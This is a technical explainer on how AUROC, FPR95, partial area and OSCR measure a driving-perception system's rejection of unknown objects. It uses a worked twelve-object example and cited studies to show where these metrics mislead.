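# AUROC and OSCR for unknown-object rejection: what they measure and where they mislead in safety-critical detection

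## What does it mean to reject an unknown object?

Unknown-object rejection is the part of machine vision that deals with objects outside the classes a system was trained to recognise. Engineers train a car's perception system on labelled examples of classes such as cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and they usually build and test it as if nothing else existed. This is called the closed-set assumption, and it fails on real roads. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 driving scenes with cameras and a laser scanner. Of these, 33 contain objects that fit none of the 19 known classes: cardboard boxes, ladders, office chairs, shopping carts, wooden boards and fallen signs.

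A detector rejects an unknown object by outputting "unknown" instead of the nearest class on its list. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write that a driving system should issue a warning and hand control to a human when it detects something absent from its training. Published results mostly use two metrics for how well systems reject unknown objects. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well a system's scores rank known objects above unknown ones. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) also accounts for whether the system assigned the known objects to the right class.

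### From an image to a decision

An image classifier is a neural network that ends in one raw number per known class, called a logit. Most classifiers then turn the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, using a formula called softmax:

score for class c = exp(logit of c) / sum of exp(logit) over all known classes

Suppose a classifier has three classes (car, cyclist, pedestrian) and an image produces logits of 4, 1 and 0. The softmax values are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier predicts "car", and the largest value, 0.936, can serve as the score, which is the number used for how much the object resembles a known class. Researchers have proposed many other scores, including the largest raw logit, but the steps that follow are the same for all of them.

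Softmax values must add up to one over the known classes, so none of the total can go to "none of these". Subtracting six from every logit in the example gives −2, −5 and −6, but the softmax value for "car" is still 0.936, even though the network now responds weakly to all three classes. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, showed the effect in practice by training a small network on the handwritten digits 0 to 9 and then feeding it characters from the Devanagari script. Most of the characters got a high score for some digit, and a threshold strict enough to reject them would also have rejected most of the real digits.

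The threshold itself is simple. *In or Out?* (2023) gives the usual rule: accept the input if its score is at or above the threshold, and reject it otherwise. An accepted object keeps its top class, and a rejected one becomes "unknown". Raising the threshold can only add rejections, among known and unknown objects alike, so every setting trades one kind of error against another. (How to choose the setting before deployment is a hard problem in its own right.)

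### Unknowns in training and unknowns in use

Showing the network some unknown objects during training helps, but only up to a point. Dhamija and colleagues explain the limit by distinguishing "known unknowns", which the designers do not want named but have pictures of, from "unknown unknowns", which belong to classes that turn up only at test time or in use. When they added handwritten Latin letters to the digit network's training as a background class, most of the Devanagari characters fell in the background region, but many still overlapped with the digits. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) notes that nobody can train a detector to discriminate against classes that no one has seen.

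The distinction is easy to lose in object detection because every detector already has a background class, which covers whatever appeared unlabelled in the training images. If thousands of those images contained unlabelled traffic cones, training has already pushed the detector to output nothing for a cone. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) criticises earlier test protocols for mixing such unlabelled objects with objects that never appeared in training. Good results on cones are weak evidence that the detector will reject a ladder if it was trained on no images of ladders.

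### Three neighbouring problems

Yang and colleagues define open-set recognition as accurately classifying objects of known classes and detecting objects of unknown ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. In most papers, "different distribution" means "different classes", so the two fields work on the same problem but test their methods differently. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, for example with six digits as known and four as unknown. OOD researchers take one whole dataset as known, such as small photographs of animals and vehicles, and another as unknown, such as pictures of house numbers.

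But a distribution can also change while the classes stay the same. A cyclist in fog looks unlike the cyclists in sunny training images but is still a cyclist. Researchers call the appearance of new classes semantic shift, and a change in how the same classes look covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. In open-set recognition, only semantic shift calls for rejection. In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues describe one of their own working systems, which has to recognise objects in snow and fog. Those conditions are out-of-distribution relative to the training images, but the system should not reject the objects. They therefore argue that an OOD detector followed by an ordinary classifier does not solve the open-set problem. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023),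 a widely used set of benchmarks, likewise describes the ideal system as one that tolerates changed conditions and flags new classes.

Not everyone accepts this. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) counts dense fog, heavy snow and heavy rain as out-of-distribution conditions that a detector should flag. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues, with medical imaging in mind, that some changes in appearance make a prediction worthless and that it should then be discarded. It concedes that the boundary is "not universally defined".

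Both camps seem right, but about different decisions. When visibility may be too poor to trust the cameras at all, an alarm about the whole image could reasonably slow the car. But when the detector is deciding whether a particular shape is a pedestrian, rejecting a pedestrian because of fog discards the most useful fact about the object, that it is a pedestrian. Light fog may not require choosing between the two views, because *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) found that it was hard to detect in street scenes and had only a minor effect on recognition. However, *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that known and unseen classes become harder to tell apart once the known ones change in appearance.

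Open-set object detection, unlike the other two problems, requires finding the objects first. A classifier receives a picture of one object, but a detector receives a whole street scene and must draw a box around each object before anything can score it. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) point out in *Beyond Known Objects* that a box can hold a known object, an unknown object, or something to disregard, such as bare road or a badly placed fragment. The detector must therefore separate objects from background and known objects from unknown ones.

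Some methods only check the boxes that an ordinary detector already outputs for unknown objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) calls this OOD object detection and reserves "open-set object detection" for methods that look for the unknown objects themselves. Open-vocabulary detection locates whatever classes a user names in a text query, so it can miss a ladder if nobody thought to include "ladder". *DDStereo* (2026) contrasts open-vocabulary detection with open-set methods, which aim to find any object absent from training and usually just label it "unknown".

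### What can happen to an object

When a system detects an object of a known class, there are three possible outcomes. The system can accept the object and classify it correctly. It can accept the object but give it the wrong class. For example, if it labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, the planning software predicts walking pace for something moving at 25 km/h. Or it can reject the object, which is a false alarm. If the object is a pedestrian, the car then treats it as unknown and loses its forecast of how people move. The car may also brake needlessly. Zhang and colleagues mention emergency stops as a fallback that deployed systems use under uncertainty, and a needless stop in fast traffic could cause a collision.

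A threshold for rejecting unknown objects does not target known objects that are assigned the wrong class. *TrustLoRA* characterises OOD detection as rejecting unknown classes but blindly accepting misclassified known objects. Misclassification detection, a separate line of work, targets these errors.

Rejection is the good outcome for an unknown object. The planner still has to steer around the object, but it does so without a wrong class label. If the system instead assigns the object to a known class, the planner receives a confident but wrong label. For example, if a shopping cart is labelled "cyclist", the planner will predict that it moves like one. If the detector draws no box at all, the object is ignored. Zhang and colleagues describe how, when this happens with road debris or fallen cargo, the perception system underestimates the risk and the planner takes no evasive action. Montoya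 and colleagues class both errors as safety-critical, but neither AUROC nor OSCR can count ignored objects because they never receive a score.

### Twelve objects on a road

In an invented example, a detector with six known classes (car, truck, bus, motorcycle, cyclist, pedestrian) has drawn boxes around twelve objects, eight known and four unknown. The threshold is 0.50.

| Object | Known or unknown | Score | Top class | Outcome at 0.50 |
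|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Known | 0.98 | Car | Accepted, right class |
| Car | Known | 0.95 | Car | Accepted, right class |
| Shopping cart | Unknown | 0.92 | Cyclist | Taken for a known class |
| Cyclist | Known | 0.90 | Pedestrian | Accepted, wrong class |
| Truck | Known | 0.85 | Truck | Accepted, right class |
| Pedestrian | Known | 0.80 | Pedestrian | Accepted, right class |
| Motorcycle | Known | 0.70 | Motorcycle | Accepted, right class |
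| Mobile bin | Unknown | 0.60 | Pedestrian | Taken for a known class |
| Bus | Known | 0.55 | Truck | Accepted, wrong class |
| Ladder | Unknown | 0.45 | Motorcycle | Rejected |
| Pedestrian | Known | 0.40 | Pedestrian | Rejected (false alarm) |
| Cardboard box | Unknown | 0.20 | Car | Rejected |

At a threshold of 0.50, the system accepts two of the four unknown objects as known classes, so the unknown acceptance rate is 2/4, or 50%, and the unknown rejection rate is the remaining 50%. It also rejects one of the eight known objects, the pedestrian at 0.40, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1/8, or 12.5%. The unknown acceptance rate and the false-alarm rate together form the operating point for this threshold.

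Two further figures depend on the predicted classes. Without rejection, six of the eight known objects would get the right class, so the closed-set accuracy is 75%. With the threshold, only five are both accepted and correctly classified, so the correct classification rate (CCR) is 5/8, or 62.5%. The CCR is lower because the threshold rejects the pedestrian, whose top class was correct.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

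Either error rate in the example, 50% or 12.5%, could appear in a paper as the "false positive rate" (FPR), depending on which class the researchers call positive. Dhamija and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat known objects as positive, so a false positive is an unknown object that the system mistook for a known one. Yan and colleagues (2026) treat unknown objects as positive, so a false positive is something known that the system flagged as unknown.

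The confusion causes the most trouble with a popular metric called FPR95 or FPR@95. To compute it, researchers set the threshold so that the system classifies 95% of the positives correctly, then report the share of negatives it gets wrong. If known objects are positive, FPR95 is the unknown acceptance rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If unknown objects are positive, it is the false-alarm rate at an unknown rejection rate of 95%.

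Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, calculated FPR95 both ways for the same classifier, which was trained on ten classes of small photographs. With pictures of textures as the unknowns, FPR95 was 46.3% when known images counted as positive and 66.9% when unknown ones did. With house numbers as the unknowns, the first figure was higher, at 24.9% against 19.2%. The two versions therefore have no fixed conversion, and a reader who compares figures across papers without checking which images count as positive can pick the wrong system.

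Becktor and colleagues found that studies citing one another switch between the two versions without saying so. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, noticed the same mismatch and added that some papers never state which class is positive. They also reverse the scores, as do Yan and colleagues, so that a more unfamiliar image gets a higher number. Reversing both the positive class and the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because the ranking comparison stays the same, but it changes FPR.

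"Unknown acceptance rate" and "false-alarm rate" avoid the problem because each name identifies the error being counted. The choice of positive class matters a lot for safety. If known objects are positive, an FPR95 of 2% means that the system accepted 2% of the unknown test objects. If unknown objects are positive, it means that the system raised false alarms on 2% of the known objects and accepted 5% of the unknown ones.

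## What does AUROC measure?

In the twelve-object example, a threshold of 0.50 gave an unknown acceptance rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. This pair of rates is one operating point, and other thresholds give other points. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal detection theory, plots all of these points, and AUROC is the area under that curve.

### Drawing the curve

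The horizontal axis shows the unknown acceptance rate. The vertical axis shows the share of known objects that the system keeps, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. A perfect system has a threshold at which it keeps every known object and accepts no unknown ones, so its curve passes through the top left corner.

The curve for the twelve objects starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is above every score and the system rejects everything. The threshold then drops past one object at a time, and the system accepts that object. Accepting one of the eight known objects moves the curve up by one eighth, and accepting one of the four unknown objects moves it right by one quarter.

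| Threshold | Newly accepted object | Unknown acceptance rate | Known objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.98 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.98 | Car | 0% | 12.5% |
| 0.95 | Car | 0% | 25% |
| 0.92 | Shopping cart (unknown) | 25% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Cyclist | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0.85 | Truck | 25% | 50% |
| 0.80 | Pedestrian | 25% | 62.5% |
| 0.70 | Motorcycle | 25% | 75% |
| 0.60 | Mobile bin (unknown) | 50% | 75% |
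| 0.55 | Bus | 50% | 87.5% |
| 0.45 | Ladder (unknown) | 75% | 87.5% |
| 0.40 | Pedestrian | 75% | 100% |
| 0.20 | Cardboard box (unknown) | 100% | 100% |

The old threshold of 0.50 falls in the row for 0.55, since no object scores between the two.

Only the steps to the right add area. Each adds a strip 0.25 wide and as tall as the share of known objects kept at that point. The four heights are 0.25, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, so the area is (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.875 + 1) / 4 = 0.719.

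### Counting pairs

Counting pairs gives the same number without drawing anything. Pairing each of the eight known objects with each of the four unknown objects makes 32 pairs. Two known objects score higher than the shopping cart, six score higher than the mobile bin, seven score higher than the ladder and all eight score higher than the cardboard box. The known object therefore scores higher in 23 of the 32 pairs, and 23/32 is 0.719.

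The two calculations give the same result because each strip's height is the share of known objects that score higher than one unknown object. When the threshold reaches the mobile bin, the system has already accepted the six of eight known objects that score higher, so that strip is 6/8 tall. Averaging the strip heights gives the share of all known-unknown pairs in which the known object scores higher, and this works for any number of objects. If a known and an unknown object have the same score, the threshold passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally. The triangle under the diagonal has half the area of the full rectangle, so a tie counts as half a pair.

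Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this to radiologists, who were already using ROC curves but had no intuitive account of what the area meant. In their example, a reader rated brain scans of 109 patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans make 2,958 pairs. With each of the 310 ties counted as half, the reader ranked the equivalent of 2,642 pairs correctly, for an area of 0.893. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The Wilcoxon test, an older test of whether one group tends to have higher values than another, is based on the same count.

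An AUROC of 0.719 means a randomly chosen known object has a 72% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. It does not mean the system handles 72% of objects correctly, since that share depends on the threshold. Scores that carry no information about whether an object is known give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Thirty-two pairs sounds like more evidence than it is, because the same twelve objects appear in them over and over. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error that takes the overlap into account:

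standard error = √{[A(1 − A) + (k − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (u − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (k × u)}

Here A is the AUROC, and k and u are the numbers of known and unknown objects. Q₁ is the chance that two random known objects both score higher than one random unknown object, and Q₂ is the chance that one random known object scores higher than two random unknown ones. For the twelve road objects, Q₁ is 0.598 and Q₂ is 0.570, which gives a standard error of 0.17, compared with 0.032 for the 109 brain scans. With an error of 0.17, an AUROC of 0.72 is compatible with either a fairly good ranking or one little better than chance.

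### How AUROC entered the field

AUROC came to unknown-object rejection through Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They proposed the largest softmax value as a simple baseline score and tested it on image, text and speech classifiers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate it.

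Hendrycks and Gimpel needed a metric other than accuracy. If 99 of every 100 objects are known, a system that never rejects anything is 99% accurate but misses every unknown object. Fairer measures of error at a single threshold depend on which threshold researchers choose, and that choice depends on how they weigh accepting unknown objects against rejecting known ones. AUROC let Hendrycks and Gimpel avoid choosing a threshold. Other researchers followed them, and by 2023 Humblot-Renaux and colleagues could not find a paper on out-of-distribution detection that left AUROC out.

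AUROC also doesn't depend on prevalence, the share of unknown objects among all objects. If the test set contained a hundred copies of every known object in the example, there would be 3,200 pairs, the known object would score higher in 2,300 of them, and AUROC would still be 0.719. *OpenAUC* (2022), which analyses metrics for open-set recognition, explains why researchers want this. The best threshold depends on how common unknown objects are, and nobody knows that during training. Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves warned that AUROC is "not ideal" when one group is far larger than the other, and they reported a second metric alongside it for that reason. (When unknown objects are rare, most alarms can be false even if AUROC is high.)

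A third convenience is that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all twelve scores in the example changes the numbers but not their order, so AUROC stays the same. This lets researchers compare a score that runs from 0 to 1 with one that has no upper limit. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a handwritten-digit classifier, most real digits scored higher than random noise, so AUROC was 90%. The noise received an average softmax value of 91%, which would look like total failure on its own.

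But a deployed system compares scores with a fixed threshold. If engineers square the scores and leave the threshold at 0.50, the motorcycle's score falls from 0.70 to 0.49 and the system rejects it, along with the mobile bin and the bus. The unknown acceptance rate falls from 50% to 25% and the false-alarm rate rises from 12.5% to 37.5%, but the AUROC stays the same.

### What AUROC assumes

The pair interpretation shows that a test AUROC is a poor guide to a system in use unless the test objects resemble those the system will meet. AUROC depends heavily on which unknown objects are in the test, though not on how many there are. In the example, the shopping cart scores lower than only 25% of the known objects, while the cardboard box scores lower than all of them. If a second shopping cart with the same score as the first replaces the box, AUROC drops from 0.719 to 17/32, or 0.53, even though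 the detector hasn't changed.

Published results vary in the same way. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier reached an AUROC of 99% when the unknowns were one type of random noise and 85% when they were printed letters. The choice of unknowns can also change which of two systems scores higher. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two published methods, ODIN and SNGP, on classifiers trained on the same ten classes of small photographs. ODIN scored 99.1% to SNGP's 97.4% on one collection of unfamiliar photographs, but 89.9% to SNGP's 99.1% on pictures of house numbers. An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the unknown objects.

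AUROC also requires a score for every object. Suppose the detector in the example draws no box around the shopping cart. The cart then drops out of the calculation, leaving 21 correctly ranked pairs out of 24, and AUROC rises from 0.719 to 0.875 even though the detector has missed an object. For this reason, Montoya and colleagues question the use of AUROC in object detection.

AUROC makes no use of the class that the system gives a known object, either. The cyclist labelled "pedestrian" scores higher than three of the four unknown objects and adds three pairs to the total, just as it would with the right label. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, see this as a mismatch between what researchers say they want, which is to catch a classifier's mistakes, and what they test. (OSCR was designed to bring the class back in.)

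Finally, AUROC gives every operating point equal weight. It is the average share of known objects kept across all unknown acceptance rates from 0% to 100%, regardless of how serious the errors are at each rate. A car developer who cannot tolerate an unknown acceptance rate above 1% will never use the other 99% of that range. The usable part is one hundredth of the graph's width, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. One system could keep nearly all known objects in that part and another nearly none, and their AUROCs could still differ by only about 0.01.

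### Equal areas under different curves

A simple model shows how large the differences can get. Suppose the scores of known objects follow a normal distribution with mean μ_K and standard deviation σ_K, and the scores of unknown objects follow another with mean μ_U and standard deviation σ_U. This model only requires that some order-preserving rescaling of the scores makes both distributions normal, because such a rescaling does not change the ROC curve. The model can therefore apply to softmax values, even though they lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot be exactly normal.

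Pick one known and one unknown object at random and subtract the unknown object's score from the known object's. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is μ_K − μ_U, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

AUROC = Φ((μ_K − μ_U) / √(σ_K² + σ_U²))

Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. Φ(1.645) is 0.95, so AUROC is 0.95 whenever the gap between the means is 1.645 times the square root of the summed variances. Many combinations of means and variances satisfy this condition.

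Now set the threshold so that the system accepts 1% of unknown objects. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is μ_U + 2.326σ_U. The share of known objects above it is:

share kept = Φ((μ_K − μ_U − 2.326σ_U) / σ_K)

If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, the gap between their means is 1.645 × √2, or 2.326. The threshold is also 2.326 above the unknown mean, so it falls on the known mean and the system keeps 50% of known objects. If the known scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the unknown scores 1, the gap is 1.645 × √5, or 3.678, and the system keeps Φ((3.678 − 2.326) / 2) = Φ(0.676), or 75%, of known objects. If the standard deviations are swapped, the gap is still 3.678, but the threshold is 4.653 above the unknown mean, and the system keeps only Φ(−0.975), or 16%.

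Three systems with the same AUROC of 0.95 keep 75%, 50% and 16% of known objects under the same safety requirement. The last would reject five out of every six cars, cyclists and pedestrians, too many for it to be usable for driving. It does so badly because its scores for unknown objects have a long upper tail. A few unknown objects look very much like known ones, and the threshold has to be set above nearly all the unknown scores.

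The system with the wide unknown scores makes up the lost area at higher unknown acceptance rates. Its curve crosses that of the system with the wide known scores at a rate of 11%, where both keep 89% of known objects. Above that rate, it keeps more of them. It would be the better choice if a developer could tolerate accepting 20% of unknown objects, even though it performs very poorly at 1%.

Hanley and McNeil write that data from perception experiments and medical imaging agree reasonably well with the curves the model predicts. Fitting the model to their 109 brain scans gave an area of 0.911, while counting pairs gave 0.893, a difference they attribute to the coarse five-point scale. Hajian-Tilaki, Hanley and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Parametric and Nonparametric Approaches to ROC Analysis*, mention the concern that the model distorts estimates when the real scores are not normally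 distributed. Here, the model only illustrates that very different curves can have the same area, so it does not need to fit any particular detector.

### FPR95 and partial area

Many papers, such as *MorphSNN* (2026), report FPR95 next to AUROC. FPR95 describes a single point on the ROC curve, where the system either keeps 95% of known objects or rejects 95% of unknown objects, depending on which class is treated as positive.

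In the twelve-object example, the system must keep all eight known objects to keep at least 95% of them. That requires a threshold of 0.40, at which it also accepts three of the four unknown objects, so FPR95 is 75%. In the other version, the system must reject all four unknown objects, so the threshold must exceed the shopping cart's score of 0.92. The system then keeps only the two cars and rejects the other six known objects, for a false-alarm rate of 75%. The two rates are equal by coincidence. With so few objects, the first depends on one low-scoring pedestrian and the second on one high-scoring shopping cart.

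FPR95 improves on AUROC by giving a pair of error rates that a system could actually have. In the two-normal model with equal spreads, a system with an AUROC of 95% still accepts 25% of unknown objects when it keeps 95% of known ones. That AUROC would count as "excellent" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, which they called debatable and which applies the label to any AUROC above 90%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, reports a similar contrast in practice, where three detectors had poor FPR95 overall even though their AUROC remained useful for certain kinds of anomaly.

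FPR95 is measured only at the threshold set by the 95% requirement, so it contains no information about the rest of the ROC curve. Some papers, including *What Information Matters?* (2026), describe FPR95 as independent of the threshold, but this is true only in the sense that nobody has to pick the threshold by hand.

Results from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues can be used to check how much FPR95 adds to AUROC. They tested ODIN and SNGP on three sets of unknown images each and reported both AUROC and FPR95, the share of unknown images accepted at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Given the AUROCs, the equal-spread model predicts five of the six shares to within about half a percentage point. For example, ODIN's AUROC of 97.9% on pictures of scenes predicts 11.0%, and the measured share was 11.4%. FPR95 therefore added little to AUROC in those five cases. In the sixth, ODIN on house numbers, the model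 predicts 44%, but the system accepted 51%. Six results from two methods are too few to generalise from, and they don't cover stricter thresholds, where the tails of the distributions matter most.

The choice of 95% can also mislead, as the three model systems show. All of them have an AUROC of 0.95.

| | Equal spreads | Known scores twice as spread out | Unknown scores twice as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
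| Known objects kept at an unknown acceptance rate of 1% | 50% | 75% | 16% |
| FPR95 with known objects positive | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| FPR95 with unknown objects positive | 25% | 15% | 35% |
| Average share of known objects kept at unknown acceptance rates of 0–5% | 60% | 79% | 37% |

Lower FPR95 is better. When known objects are the positive class, FPR95 ranks the system with widely spread unknown scores first, although that system is by far the worst at an unknown acceptance rate of 1%. This happens because keeping 95% of known objects requires a lenient threshold, at which these systems accept between 15% and 35% of unknown objects. When unknown objects are the positive class, FPR95 fixes the unknown acceptance rate at 5%, which is closer to the 1% requirement, and ranks the systems correctly. For safety, it seems better to fix the rate of the dangerous error at the level the application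 requires and report the rate of the other error, as the first row does.

The last row uses partial area, which covers a range of operating points instead of one. *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve* (McClish, 1989) proposed it for comparisons in which only some false-positive rates matter. Researchers choose a range on the horizontal axis, such as unknown acceptance rates from 0% to 5%, and measure only the area under the curve within that range. Dividing this area by the width of the range gives the average share of known objects kept within it. For the 0% to 5% range, the pair interpretation becomes the probability that a random known object scores higher than an unknown object drawn at random from the 5% of unknown objects with the highest scores.

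Partial area doesn't assume that every operating point matters, and it is less tied to a single threshold than FPR95. But someone has to justify the range, preferably before seeing the results, because the choice of range can change which of two systems ranks higher when their curves cross. Partial area also needs many more unknown test objects. In the twelve-object example, the partial area for unknown acceptance rates from 0% to 25% depends on only one unknown object, the shopping cart. Even with 1,000 unknown test objects, the range from 0% to 1% depends on only the ten that score highest.

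## What does OSCR add to AUROC?

AUROC ignores the predicted class, so its 23 correctly ranked pairs in the road example include five that involve the mislabelled cyclist or the mislabelled bus. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) counts a known object only if the system both accepts it and classifies it correctly.

### Drawing the OSCR curve

Dhamija and colleagues introduced the OSCR curve in 2018, adapting it from open-set face recognition. A face recognition system compares each face with a list of enrolled people, and it has to reject anyone not on the list and name everyone else correctly. Researchers in that field therefore plot the detection and identification rate, which is the share of enrolled people whom the system both accepts and names correctly. The OSCR curve plots the equivalent rate for object classes.

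For a threshold θ, its two axes are:

CCR(θ) = known objects with the right top class and a score above θ / all known objects

FPR(θ) = unknown objects with a score of θ or more / all unknown objects

This FPR is the unknown acceptance rate, so the horizontal axis is the same as in the ROC curve. The vertical axis changes from the share of known objects kept to the correct classification rate (CCR). The original definition uses the largest softmax value as the score, but later papers use other scores in the same formulas.

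For the twelve objects, the OSCR curve takes the same steps as the ROC curve, except that the OSCR curve doesn't rise when a known object is assigned the wrong class. The table gives each curve's highest point at each unknown acceptance rate.

| Threshold | Unknown acceptance rate | Known objects kept (ROC curve) | CCR (OSCR curve) | Kept with the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
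| 0.70 | 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 87.5% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 0.40 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 25% |

The ROC curve always ends at 100%, while the OSCR curve ends at the closed-set accuracy, here 75%, because the system rejects nothing at the lowest threshold. The last column is the gap between the two curves. Plotting both on the same axes shows all three outcomes for known objects: the OSCR curve is the share accepted with the right class, the gap is the share accepted with the wrong class, and the distance from the ROC curve up to 100% is the share rejected, which is the false-alarm rate.

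The area under the OSCR curve (AUOSCR) again consists of four strips, one per unknown object. Their heights are 0.25, 0.625, 0.625 and 0.75, so the area is 2.25 / 4 = 0.563.

Like the ROC curve, the OSCR curve does not depend on how common unknown objects are in the test or on the scale of the scores. Dhamija and colleagues contrasted it with an earlier plot of accuracy against confidence, which treats all unknown objects as one extra class. Squaring a network's softmax values, which keeps the scores in the same order, made the network appear better on the earlier plot but did not change its OSCR curve. They also suggest putting the raw number of accepted unknown objects on the horizontal axis when comparing systems that were tested on different numbers of them.

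### The area as a share of pairs

*OpenAUC* proves that AUOSCR, like AUROC, can be read as a probability over pairs. It is the probability that a random known object is classified correctly *and* scores higher than a random unknown object. In the example, two correctly classified known objects score higher than the shopping cart, five higher than the mobile bin, five higher than the ladder and six higher than the cardboard box. That makes 18 of 32 pairs, or 0.563. The paper calls this quantity OpenAUC, and its version allows the rejection score to come from a different part of the system than the class prediction.

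The pair form leads to a useful factorisation:

AUOSCR = closed-set accuracy × AUROC among the correctly classified known objects

In the example, six known objects are classified correctly, and they form 24 pairs with the unknown objects. The known object scores higher in 18 of the 24 pairs, so AUOSCR is 0.75 × 0.75.

AUOSCR therefore has no fixed scale. It equals the closed-set accuracy if every correctly classified known object scores higher than every unknown one. If the system assigns scores at random, AUOSCR averages half the closed-set accuracy. For the road detector, perfect rejection would give 0.75 and random scores would average 0.375, so 0.563 is halfway between them. An AUOSCR of 0.60 would mean perfect rejection for a classifier with 60% accuracy, but a ranking not much better than chance for one with 99% accuracy.

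Accuracy and AUROC together limit what AUOSCR can be. For any pair, let a be 1 if the known object has the right class and 0 if not. Let b be 1 if the known object scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and ½ if the scores tie. Averaged over all pairs, a gives the accuracy, b gives AUROC and the product ab gives AUOSCR. The product is never larger than a or b, so AUOSCR cannot exceed either average. Also, (1 − a)(1 − b) is never negative, and multiplying it out gives ab ≥ a + b − 1. Averaging both facts over all pairs gives:

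max(0, accuracy + AUROC − 1) ≤ AUOSCR ≤ min(accuracy, AUROC)

For the road detector, AUOSCR can range from 0.469 to 0.719. It reaches the lower limit when every misclassified known object scores higher than every unknown object, meaning the classifier is most confident where it is wrong.

The limits on AUOSCR differ by one minus the larger of accuracy and AUROC, unless the lower limit is zero. If either accuracy or AUROC is 99%, the other determines AUOSCR to within one percentage point, so reporting AUOSCR adds almost nothing. It adds most when the classifier makes many mistakes and AUROC is also mediocre.

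### Why accuracy and AUROC are not enough

Many papers report closed-set accuracy and AUROC as separate numbers. *OpenAUC* argues that these describe separate tasks, while a deployed system has to do both at once. For example, the pedestrian that the system rejects at a threshold of 0.50 still counts as correct in closed-set accuracy.

The paper also proves that for any imperfect system, a worse one exists with the same sum of accuracy and AUROC, and that the same is true of their product. The road detector shows how. Suppose the misclassified cyclist and the correctly classified pedestrian swap scores, giving the pedestrian 0.90 and the cyclist 0.40. The set of known scores is the same, so AUROC is still 0.719, and accuracy is still 75%. But at a threshold of 0.50, the system now accepts the pedestrian with the right class and rejects the misclassified cyclist. The CCR rises from 62.5% to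 75%, and AUOSCR rises from 0.563 to 0.625 (20/32). Other arrangements of the eight known scores can lower AUOSCR to 0.469, again without changing accuracy or AUROC.

A milder version occurs with real networks. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose GHOST, a score that lowers an object's top logit when the network's internal features look unusual for the predicted class. They tested it on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On DenseNet-121, an older network, with unknown classes chosen to resemble the known ones, GHOST had an AUROC of 0.72 and the largest softmax value had 0.71. But GHOST had the lower AUOSCR, at 0.58 compared with 0.60 for softmax. Both scores use the same predicted classes, so the accuracy is identical, and GHOST's higher AUROC must come from images that the network misclassified. The differences are small, but a reader with only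 accuracy and AUROC would have picked GHOST over softmax.

*OpenAUC* also tested whether the combination matters in training. It trained one version of a network to improve accuracy and AUROC as separate goals, and another to improve AUOSCR directly. The second had the higher AUOSCR on all six benchmarks, by between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the second version was trained to improve the metric used in the comparison. On the benchmark with the largest gap, results also varied by about four points between trials.

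### Reading the curve at low acceptance rates

In their main results, Dhamija and colleagues reported the CCR at four unknown acceptance rates rather than areas. They tested the digit networks with 10,032 Devanagari characters as the unknowns. They compared the plain softmax network and the one with a background class for Latin letters against two new training methods that also used the letters. The Entropic Open-Set loss trains the network to spread its softmax values evenly over the ten digits for letters. The Objectosphere loss also makes the network's internal response weak for letters and strong for digits.

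| Training method | CCR at an unknown acceptance rate of 0.1 | At 0.01 | At 0.001 | At 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Background class | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Entropic Open-Set | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Objectosphere | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

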